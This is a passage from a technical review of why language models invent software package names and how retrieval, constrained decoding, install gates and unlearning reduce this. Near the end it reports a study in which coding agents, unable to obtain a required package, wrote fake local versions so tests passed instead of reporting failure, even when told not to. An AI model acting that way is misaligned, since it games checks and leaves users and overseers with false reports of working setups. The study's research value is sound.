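In pretraining, a model learns to give each piece of text roughly the probability it has in the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that such a model will state falsehoods even if its training data contain none. This claim is weak on its own, since any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a false one. It is harder to determine how often a model will do so.

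Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate that also accounts for prompts and "I don't know" answers. Their main example is birthdays. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. They estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new.

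Suppose the training data contain ten statements of birthdays, five about Ada, three about Ben and one each about Cleo and Dan. Two of the ten are one-offs, so about 20% of further statements should concern people who are not in the data. A model that imitates the text will give dates for those people too, and nearly all of the dates will be wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

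error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 when the answer is a day of the year. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to its likelier outputs and the share of the training text those outputs make up. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because if the two differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

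With *s* = 0.20, 100 million examples and *δ* = 0, the middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so at least 18% of the answers are wrong. With 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information.

For packages, the question might be "Which package does this job?" Suppose that 5% of 100 million such examples appear only once and that each question has 1,000 plausible wrong answers. The bound is then 0.05 − 0.002 − 0.015, or about 3.3%. Popular libraries add nothing to *s* because they appear thousands of times, so the risk comes from rare packages. The 5% is only an illustration, and measuring the actual share would require access to a developer's training data.

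The bound's assumptions also fit packages poorly. They are that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that users ask the same questions that appear in the training text. But several packages may suit a job, and package names follow patterns, so a model can sometimes produce a real name that was not in its training text. A wrong answer may also be a real package that does something else. The 3.3% is therefore not a minimum rate of invented names.

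A more general result by Kalai and colleagues is closer to the package problem, because it concerns how well a model separates valid outputs from plausible errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is now the number of valid outputs and *E* the number of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the names are real, in proportion to their use, and half are invented ones picked at random. The model "accepts" a name if it gives that name a probability above 1/*E*. It can misclassify names in two ways:

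- It accepts an invented name. This adds 1/(2*E*) to the misclassification rate, but the model produces the name with a probability above 1/*E*, so the error rate rises by at least twice as much.
- It rejects a real name. A calibrated model gives the names below the cut-off as much total probability as the training text does. Real names below the cut-off can take up at most *V*/*E* of that, so the rest falls on invented ones.

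PyPI has about 857,000 names, according to Churilov. If there were also 10 million plausible names that nobody had published, *V*/*E* would be about 0.086. A calibrated model that misclassified 10% of the names in the test would then invent at least 11% of the names it produced.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for packages that work with a weather centre's tools, its answer mixed real names with invented ones. They conclude that the model can name valid packages but does not reliably distinguish them from plausible alternatives, so the problem is not simply a lack of knowledge.

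The one-off explanation does not easily account for invented references to books and articles, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An article usually appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in other articles, so few references should be one-offs, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. If they are right, counting one-offs cannot predict the error rate even for some well-documented facts. Package names could easily be another such case.

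*Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training data are large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable unseen facts are.

A finished product can still avoid inventing answers. For example, a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never invent anything. In the theory, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated, and training after pretraining can cause this miscalibration. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

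### Names built from reusable parts

Package names often follow a pattern. Extensions for the web framework Flask include Flask-Login, Flask-Mail and Flask-Limiter, so a model can learn to write the framework's name, a hyphen and a word for the job. Suppose a user wants an extension that nobody has written, and the model gives these three parts illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The made-up name then has a probability of 0.27. By comparison, the first token of a real but unguessable name, such as that of the web server uvicorn, might have a probability of 0.03. No step in this calculation checks whether the name exists.

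In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-Coder 7B a prompt about writing a Python web framework and tracked the probabilities of four package names. Two invented names started with high probabilities, while two valid ones, including `uvicorn`, started near zero. Both invented names repeated terms from the prompt, which is a sensible guess because many packages are named after what they work with, as `redis` is for the Redis database. This is only one example, however, and the team had chosen its prompts because they produced invented names.

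More than half of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one edit from a registered name, but this similarity can't count as further evidence without a comparison with equally long made-up names that no model suggested. Churilov dropped a looser measure, under which 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a registered name, because the registries hold so many names that such a loose match is uninformative.

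A model that follows naming conventions can produce real library names, such as Flask-Login, as well as invented ones. The conventions therefore explain what a guess looks like, but not why the model guesses instead of abstaining.

### Mistakes in public text

A model may also repeat a name that somebody else got wrong. For example, later models could have learned `react-codeshift` from the many repositories that copied it.

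Errors in public text would explain why different companies' models invent the same names. Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of invented names they share by the number that either of them invented. The highest overlap was 0.34, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. The average over all pairs was 0.22.

Anthropic's two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had one of the lowest overlaps, at 0.18. Models from the same company probably share more training text than models from rival companies, so this low overlap counts against shared text as the main cause. However, the two models' training data may differ more than outsiders can tell.

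Common naming conventions would also produce overlaps, and Churilov's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would search for each shared name in public text from before the models' training cutoffs. If a name appeared nowhere, the models probably did not copy it. Models can also invent names without copying them, since the bounds of Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text.

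### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers judge the result with tests, and most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. With one point for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing earns

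0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

In general, if *c* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty, a guess earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*L*. This is above zero when *c*/(1 − *c*) > *L*. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, a test can therefore set

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The condition becomes *c*/(1 − *c*) > *t*/(1 − *t*), which is true exactly when *c* > *t*.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Average score of a guess at confidence 0.3 | At confidence 0.8 |
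|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a confidence of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than it gives for a fair answer that contains invented details.

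Grading by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable model. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error it scores about −56 per 100 questions, compared with about −5 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

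Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. With GPT-5, the safeguard raised the score under a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.28. It also lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

One proposal is to state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust. Four models tested this way abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still guessed too often. Under stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

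These experiments show which behaviour accuracy scores favour, but not how much of today's guessing those scores caused. Measuring that would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules. Developers can also reduce guessing without changes to the usual leaderboards, as Google did between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Do coding tests punish invented names?

Coding tests favour guessing over admitting uncertainty, even though they run the program. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model 2,294 real problems from GitHub and checks whether its changes pass the project's tests. An invented import usually makes the program crash, which scores zero, but admitting uncertainty also scores zero. *L* is therefore 0 in the formula, and a model with a 30% chance of naming the right package scores better on average by guessing.

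In several situations, even the crash does not happen:

- The exercise needs no outside package.
- The invented name appears only in an install command or a recommendation that the test never runs.
- An agent tries an invented name, sees the installation fail and switches to a real package. The test checks only the finished code, but on a user's computer the first attempt could have installed an attacker's package.
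- An attacker has registered the name and supplied working functions along with the malware.

Results in *LLM Ghostbusters* suggest that scores on some popular tests depend little on how often a model invents package names. Spracklen and colleagues used a simple form of retraining to cut DeepSeek-Coder 7B's share of invented names from 21.23% to 7.2%, on prompts related to ones that had produced many such names. The model's average on four sets of short programming problems barely changed, from 66.98 to 66.95. Retraining a larger DeepSeek model cut invented names from 27.75% to 13.75% and left its coding average almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at the coding scores would have no reason to prefer the retrained models.

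### Signals inside the model

A model might guess because nothing inside it marks the fact as missing, or because such a signal exists but has too little influence on the output. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all released that year. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set, many of which correspond to something people can recognise.

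The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four subjects, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

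In the chat version of the smaller Gemma, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. It also made the model invent an answer to a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, which the model had otherwise declined. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

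The strengthening was around twice the size of the model's normal internal state, so it shows what the features can do more than what they usually do. Refusals also fell sharply when the team changed the network so that no part of it could produce the unknown-entity feature, and this result is more informative about normal behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so later training seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal.

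In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why such signals fail. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters both answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each reply, they measured the margin between the model's score for the most likely token that starts an answer and its score for the most likely token that starts an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

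Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about whether a question could be answered. But 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, which favours answering, with rates ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. In one example the margin was 3.25, which means the first token of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the first token of an abstention. The parts of the network that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

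Amplifying the later parts hardly helped, even by a factor of 1,000. A small separate program that read the signals from both kinds of part chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin. Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as one of control, not knowledge, but that may not hold for every question. The margin separates the two kinds of question well on average but far from perfectly, so some of the 27% may have produced no useful signal.

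These findings may or may not apply to package names, which neither team tested. A question about Wilson Brown contains the name, and the features that Ferrando and colleagues found activate at the name's last token. A request for a package usually describes a task, so the model has to produce the name. A signal that the name is unfamiliar might appear only after the model has written it. If so, asking the model afterwards whether each package exists could give it a better chance to use the signal.

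### The role of sampling

Software normally draws each token at random, but unlucky draws don't seem to explain most invented names. If they did, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, should remove most of them. Most of the names that Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues counted in 2024 came from package lists requested at an almost greedy setting, and many were still invented. Nguyen and colleagues used fully greedy decoding, and their models still answered many questions that had no answer.

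This rules out random sampling as the main cause. More randomness can still increase errors, as it did for the open models in the 2024 study.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, not the most probable whole name, so the result does not show that a model gives the invented name a higher probability than any real one. Suppose a real package's name is a single token with a probability of 0.3. The token `py` has a probability of 0.4 because many names begin with it, and ten continuations follow it with a probability of about 0.1 each. Greedy decoding picks `py` and then the most probable continuation, which gives a name with a probability of about 0.04. If nobody has published a package under that name, the model has invented one even though it gave a real name about seven times the probability.

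### Which causes are specific to code

Facts that appear only once in the training data and scoring that rewards guesses lead to errors about birthdays as much as about package names. The evidence about internal signals comes entirely from general questions. Public mistakes are also a general problem, but they spread more easily in software because people copy install commands exactly and agents can repeat them without anyone reading them.

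The cause most specific to code is naming conventions. People name packages and functions by rule, and a model can follow the same rule to produce a name for a package or function that does not exist. This depends more on the task than on the model, since a general model that writes Python uses the same conventions.

Specialising a model in code could raise or lower the rate at which it invents package names. More code should leave fewer packages that appear only once or never in the training data, but it also trains the model more on the naming conventions that make an invented name probable. The two effects may partly cancel out, which would fit the nearly identical rates of Code Llama 34B and the version trained further on Python.

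## Checking package names while code is written

A check that a package name exists can run before the model answers, as it writes each token, after it finishes, or just before an install command runs. None of these checks changes the model's weights. Some work far better than others, and even a perfect existence check lets through a real package that is wrong for the task or belongs to an attacker.

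### Retrieval, self-review and layer contrast

Retrieval for package names usually takes four steps:

1. Software converts the description of each package in the registry into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. It converts the user's request in the same way.
3. It finds the packages whose embeddings are closest to the request, for example the nearest five.
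4. It adds those packages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

In self-review, a model is prompted to check and revise its own answer, possibly several times, without using a package registry. This could help if the model can recognise an unfamiliar name only after writing it. But it checks the name using the same incomplete knowledge it used to write it.

Other methods change how the software picks each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can read a next-token prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one. A method called DoLa assumes that early layers mostly capture surface patterns and that later ones add facts. It therefore favours tokens that gain probability between the two:

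score = log(late probability / early probability)

DoLa scores only tokens with a reasonably high probability in the last layer. Suppose that between an earlier layer and the last, the probability of `py` rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and that of `uv`, the start of the real name uvicorn, rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The score is the log of the last probability divided by the earlier one, so `py` scores log 1.125, or 0.12, and `uv` scores log 6, or 1.79. DoLa selects `uv` without looking up any package name, even though `py` is more probable in the last layer.

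Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* that contrasting layers at every token can cause new mistakes. Their method, ActLCD, uses reinforcement learning to train a small controller that decides when to contrast them. ActLCD lowered the rate of invented packages by up to 9.23 percentage points compared with greedy decoding, and DoLa also lowered it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the time per token rose from 62 milliseconds to 82 with DoLa and 85 with ActLCD.

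### Seven defences on eight small models

A comparison published by Djire and colleagues in August 2026 gave much worse results for layer contrast. They tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. GPT-4o mini wrote 1,000 tasks each for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust from the descriptions of popular packages. The models had to reply with only a list of packages, and the team ran every test three times. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from both the registry as of 4 March 2026 and the list of modules that come with the language.

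The table shows the Python results.

| Defence | Invented names, reported average | Models whose rate fell, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | – |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 8 |
| Self-review | 19.0% | 5 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.3% | 3 |
| Nudging (a second model picks the token when the first is unsure) | 21.3% | 6 |
| Contrast between a stronger and a weaker model | 26.7% | 5 |
| Selective layer contrast | 27.6% | 5 |
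| DoLa | 32.3% | 5 |

The 24.7% average pools every name from all the models, so models that write long lists count for more, but the figures for retrieval, self-review and DoLa match plain averages of the eight models' rates. The plain average without a defence is 22.2%, so retrieval still cuts the rate by about half.

DoLa made the average worse because of the two DeepSeek-Coder models, whose rates rose to 87.3% and 79.2%. For the other six, the average fell from 21.6% to 15.3%, slightly better than the 16.3% from greedy decoding. Djire and colleagues used one configuration for all models, so better settings might have prevented the DeepSeek failures. Their version of selective layer contrast used a fixed rule, contrasting layers whenever the model's uncertainty passed a threshold, apparently instead of the trained controller, so it is a weak test of ActLCD. Zhang and colleagues had already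 found that simple confidence thresholds did worse than their controller on a set of reasoning questions.

For Llama and the larger DeepSeek-Coder, the published rates with greedy decoding exactly match those with no defence in all four languages. Random sampling should almost never produce such a match, so the two settings may not have differed for these models.

Counting standard-library modules such as `os` as real names lowers the rate of invented names more for some defences than for others. Without this correction, the Python rate would be 9.4 points higher for self-review but only 2.8 points higher for retrieval, which steers the model towards names in the registry. Greedy decoding would also appear better than self-review, with a rate of 27.4% compared with 28.4%. The correction is right for import statements but too lenient for install commands, since `pip install os` fails even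 though `os` is a real module.

Retrieval also worked well in Ruby, where the plain average fell from 35.1% to 11.7%, and in Rust, where it fell from 38.2% to 13.3%. In JavaScript, the average rose from 23.4% to 36.1%, and seven of the eight models got worse. Djire and colleagues suspect the cause was the npm index or the way their system searched it, and advise checking both before relying on them.

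Inventing fewer package names does not guarantee better recommendations. Greedy decoding had the highest utility score regardless of how the team built its reference sets. But the utility results apparently leave out retrieval, so retrieval may have replaced some invented names with real packages that don't suit the task. Some methods also damaged the code when the models wrote whole programs. With nudging, 29% of the Rust programs from the larger DeepSeek-Coder had syntax errors.

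When the prompt contained a made-up package, retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. In the best case, retrieval cut the larger Gemma's Python rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. In Ruby, it lowered the same model's rate only from 90.2% to 82.5%.

These percentages should not be applied to frontier models. The five that Churilov tested in 2026 invented between 4.4% and 6.0% of Python package names with no defence, about half the small models' rate with retrieval. The two studies used different prompts and counting methods, but the gap is large. A frontier model has less to gain from retrieval and may be better at reviewing its own answers.

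### Allowing only registered names

Retrieval and self-review make invented package names less likely, but constrained decoding can make them impossible. Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, a two-part system that uses constrained decoding.

The first is a parser that distinguishes prose, ordinary code and install commands as the model writes them. When it finds `pip install` in a code block, it treats the rest of the line as package names. Everywhere else, PackMonitor does not change the model's probabilities.

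The second part contains the 706,618 names that were on PyPI at the time. It stores them as an automaton, a network of states in which every path spells a valid name, one character at a time. A token can contain several characters, so PackMonitor checks whether all of them can follow what the model has already written. If they can't, it sets the token's probability to zero. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete valid name.

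Suppose the list has just three names, `flask`, `flask-login` and `flask-mail`. The user has asked for a rate limiter, and the model has written `pip install flask`. With made-up probabilities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-l` | 0.60 | Yes, towards `flask-login` | 0.80 |
| `-c` | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| `-m` | 0.10 | Yes, towards `flask-mail` | 0.13 |
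| End of name | 0.05 | Yes, `flask` is complete | 0.07 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.75, so PackMonitor divides each token's probability by 0.75. Suppose the software then draws `-l`. The model now gives a probability of 0.9 to `im`, the next part of Flask-Limiter, and 0.1 to `og`. Flask-Limiter is not on this short list, so PackMonitor blocks `im` and the probability of `og` becomes 1. The finished command installs Flask-Login, which manages user logins and does not limit request rates.

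The real list includes Flask-Limiter, so this particular mistake would not happen. But the same kind of mistake can happen whenever the model starts to write a name that nobody has published. The blocking then forces it to write some registered name instead, which may have nothing to do with the task. Once the command has begun, the model can't stop and write that no suitable package exists.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,000 tasks for each model, meant to provoke invented names. Without a defence, the models' rates of invented names ranged from 3.25% for Qwen2.5-Coder to 8.39% for DeepSeek-Coder. PackMonitor reduced all five rates to zero. Retrieval reduced DeepSeek-Coder's rate only to 5.77% and did not reduce Qwen2.5-Coder's, which was 3.33%.

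The zero result follows from PackMonitor's design, so the side effects are more informative. Answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. The largest increase was 0.58 seconds, for Code Llama. Building the automaton takes about 4.4 seconds, but PackMonitor does that once and then loads the stored copy in 0.08 seconds. The number of recommended packages changed little for four of the models, but Code Llama's rose from 1,004 to 1,514, and the paper does not explain why. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, did not change, but this is weak evidence that PackMonitor is harmless, because those exercises rarely call for an install command and PackMonitor does nothing without one.

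The guarantee has narrow limits:

- It covers names after `pip install` in a chat answer. Liu and colleagues did not test dependency files such as `requirements.txt`, or coding agents.
- It depends on the list. An old list blocks packages published since, and a list with errors passes those errors on.
- It covers the name only, so the package may still lack the function that the program calls.
- It needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step. People who run an open model have that access, but users of a hosted model usually depend on the provider to add such a filter.

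### Registered names that are still dangerous

When an attacker registers an invented name, it appears on PyPI's list of packages, and PackMonitor allows it once somebody updates PackMonitor's copy of that list. An older copy would block the attacker's package, but also every legitimate package published since the copy was made. A company can avoid this trade-off by loading its own list of approved packages, which Liu and colleagues say PackMonitor supports.

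An install command for an unregistered name fails even without an existence check, so the check's main security benefit is keeping invented names out of files and instructions, where an attacker could exploit them later.

Raj and Sahu's detector, built for small models that people run on their own computers, is also designed to flag suspicious packages that do exist. After the PyPI lookup, it applies a second layer, a classifier made of 400 decision trees. The classifier uses eight features of the name, such as its length and its similarity to a popular package, and two features of the package's record (the number of maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub).

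Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check would miss half the problem, because half of the detector's warnings concerned packages already on PyPI. But many of those 90 warnings were for correct import names, including 36 for `pil` alone, and the team did not check every flagged package.

The classifier may also be more complicated than necessary. A rule that flags a package only if it has no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did just as well on the test data. The test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model, so neither result is precise. PyPI's public data rarely shows maintainers, so in practice the rule may depend only on the GitHub link. An attacker can easily add one, and Raj and Sahu did not test that.

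They built the detector into an agent that asks the model to try again whenever the detector flags a name. With Llama 3.1 8B, 186 of 300 prompts passed on the first attempt and another 28 after a retry. The agent sent 85 of the remaining prompts to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which produced a clean answer for only 14. The larger model often failed because it invented the same names. A fallback from a different model family might do better, but nobody has tested one here.

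A detector can also report how confident it is instead of simply passing or failing a name. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, start each warning rule with imaginary past results and update them as people check its warnings. For a package that is less than 180 days old and names no author, they start with three correct warnings out of ten:

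confidence = (3 + correct warnings) / (10 + warnings checked)

The starting confidence is 30%. One false alarm lowers it to 3/11, or 27%, and 20 in a row would lower it to 10%. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A company could block anything above 90% and send anything else above 20% to a person for review.

The team tested this on Python programs written by six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks with well-known libraries, it found no invented imports after correcting for import names that differ from install names. In 600 programs for prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries by name, it found 244 invented imports. Churilov's study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented 5.13% of Python names there, so the choice of tasks makes a large difference.

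The check for young packages with no named author added ten warnings, all about two packages that the prompts had mentioned. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious, so nobody knows whether these warnings were right. They describe the 30% as an engineer's judgement, not a measurement. The approach gives reviewers a sensible way to rank warnings, but it has not yet caught a known attack.

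Databases of known malicious packages provide firmer evidence. Churilov looked names up in one, OSV. These databases list a package only after somebody has identified it as malicious, so they offer little protection in the first hours of an attack.

### Agents that look packages up

A coding agent can search the web or query a registry before it chooses a package. Park (2025) described an early test of this for the security company Trend Micro in *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*. Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models, then took the ten tasks that produced the most invented names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Cursor also had tools for searching the web and current documentation. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor invented the fewest, but still invented some.

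The halving is a rough estimate because Park picked the tasks on which the plain models had done worst, and some improvement on those would be likely by chance. Many of the tasks also asked for the "latest" version of a library that does not exist. In three of the five failures that Park prints, the prompt had requested every missing package by name. Even with search tools, the agents sometimes wrote such a name into the code.

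Agents that have access to a package registry don't always consult it. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in late 2026. They measured outdated versions, not invented names, but their records show when the agents looked things up. In Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust projects, the agents mostly added packages with commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which query the registry automatically. For Java projects, which list their packages in a file, Opus queried the registry first in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. For GitHub Actions, which has no such command, both agents wrote version numbers from memory, and the versions were out of date in all 60 runs.

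### A gate before installation

An installation gate makes the check compulsory. YUL, a gate built by Sharma and colleagues, uses a hook, which is a program that the agent's software runs automatically before certain actions. When the agent tries to save a file that lists the project's packages, YUL looks up each package. If a package doesn't exist or its version is out of date, YUL blocks the save and returns a message with the fix, which for a nonexistent package is to use a real one instead. YUL then checks the next attempt the same way.

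When the agent first wrote an outdated version, this led to the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek. The tasks concerned each registry's ten most downloaded packages, so the study does not show how well YUL handles invented names. YUL also lets through any install command without a version number, because such a command fetches the latest release anyway, so an attacker's package could be installed this way. Park recommends running automatic installs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access that is deleted afterwards. A sandbox limits the damage from a malicious package even if every check on its name has failed.

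Blocking a package can also lead an agent to fake it. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up projects that needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The honest response was to report that the setup was impossible. Instead, the agent SetupX, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, made the tests pass in all 16 runs, typically by writing a fake local version of the package. After Matter added a rule against this to the prompt, it still happened in 15 of 24 runs.

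A direct rule worked much better when the agent also had a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simple agent that Matter built for the purpose, neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked the package in any of 16 runs. One of the older agents, Repo2Run, also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. A gate that only tells an agent to find a real package gives it no way to report that no suitable one exists, so the agent may pick an unsuitable package or write a fake.

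## Retraining code models against registries and documentation

A check on package names helps only where somebody has set it up. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the model should invent fewer names even where no check is in place. The four main methods use an outside record to tell good outputs from bad ones. Adaptive unlearning and model editing use PyPI's list of packages, and CodeSimpleQA and ReCode use software documentation.

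Liu and colleagues report in *PackMonitor* that, in earlier work, plain supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of invented package names to as low as 2.66% for some models, but made the models worse at other tasks.

### Adaptive unlearning

Unlearning is training that makes a model less likely to produce particular outputs. It usually starts from a fixed list, such as private documents that the model should forget. No such list exists for invented package names, because nobody knows what a model will make up until it does so. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues therefore built a loop that finds the names during training, which they call adaptive unlearning:

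1. The current model writes five programs for each training prompt. It then lists the packages each program needs and other packages that would be useful for the task.
2. Software looks up every listed name in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
3. The software marks each token as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or neither.
4. The model trains on the marked text for up to 20 passes before the loop starts again with fresh samples.
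5. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues with the new version.

Each class of token has its own loss. For tokens in real names, it is the ordinary −log *p*, which makes those names more probable. For tokens in invented names, the team uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), which compares the model's current probability for the name with the original model's:

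loss = −log σ(−*β* log(*p* now / *p* originally)) = log(1 + (*p* now / *p* originally)^*β*)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets the strength. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. It falls to about 0.10 when the name's probability is a tenth of its original value and 0.01 when it is a hundredth, so lowering the probability further soon reduces the loss very little. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, minimises log *p* instead, which falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training therefore never stops pushing *p* down, which can damage the rest of the model.

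All other tokens, such as punctuation and ordinary code, also get the ordinary loss, to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the team's first version, these tokens had no loss. The model's coding ability dropped severely, and it sometimes produced text without stopping.

Spracklen and colleagues retrained two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of package names that were invented and the average score on four sets of short programming problems.

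| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 21.23 | 66.98 | 27.75 | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20 | 66.95 | 13.75 | 77.35 |
| NPO alone | 14.17 | 66.07 | 17.58 | 76.17 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84 | 51.65 | 16.66 | 67.82 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56 | 68.57 | 6.13 | 73.17 |

Partial model collapse repeatedly trains a model on selected answers of its own, which narrows the range of its output. This method lowered both models' coding scores by many points. Adaptive unlearning cut invented names by 88% in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. The smaller model's coding average rose slightly, but the larger model's fell by 4.2 points. The team suspects, but did not test, that the larger model's average fell because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for any one token, which gives each part a patchier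 training signal.

The 88% comes from an easy test of generalisation. Spracklen and colleagues trained the model on 20 prompts and tested it on 40 ChatGPT variants of them, two for each. Training had also used reworded prompts. The result therefore shows that the model can handle new wordings of familiar tasks, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on tasks it has not trained on.

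The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. On the 7B model, adaptive unlearning used a learning rate (the size of each update) five times as high as gradient ascent and ran for much longer, so some of its advantage may come from more training. The fairest comparison is on the 16B model, where the team also ran the loop without the loss that reinforces real names, at an even higher learning rate. That version reached 7.11% invented names, close to the full method's 6.13%, but its coding average fell to 61.97. For that model, suppression seems to account for most of the reduction in invented names, while reinforcing real ones helps to protect the model's coding.

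To see how far the side effects spread, the team measured the KL divergence between the retrained and original models. For the 7B model, it was 1.42 on package lists, 0.99 on general instructions and 0.08 on ordinary code. The team stresses the 18-to-1 ratio between package lists and ordinary code as a sign of a precise edit. However, the model's answers to general instructions changed nearly as much as its package lists, and the coding tests don't measure whether those answers got worse.

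A registry lookup can also accept a valid name that is a poor answer. In the team's example about a web framework, retraining raised the probability of two valid names almost to certainty. One was `wsgiref`, which the lookup accepted and training reinforced, even though it comes with Python and does not need to be installed.

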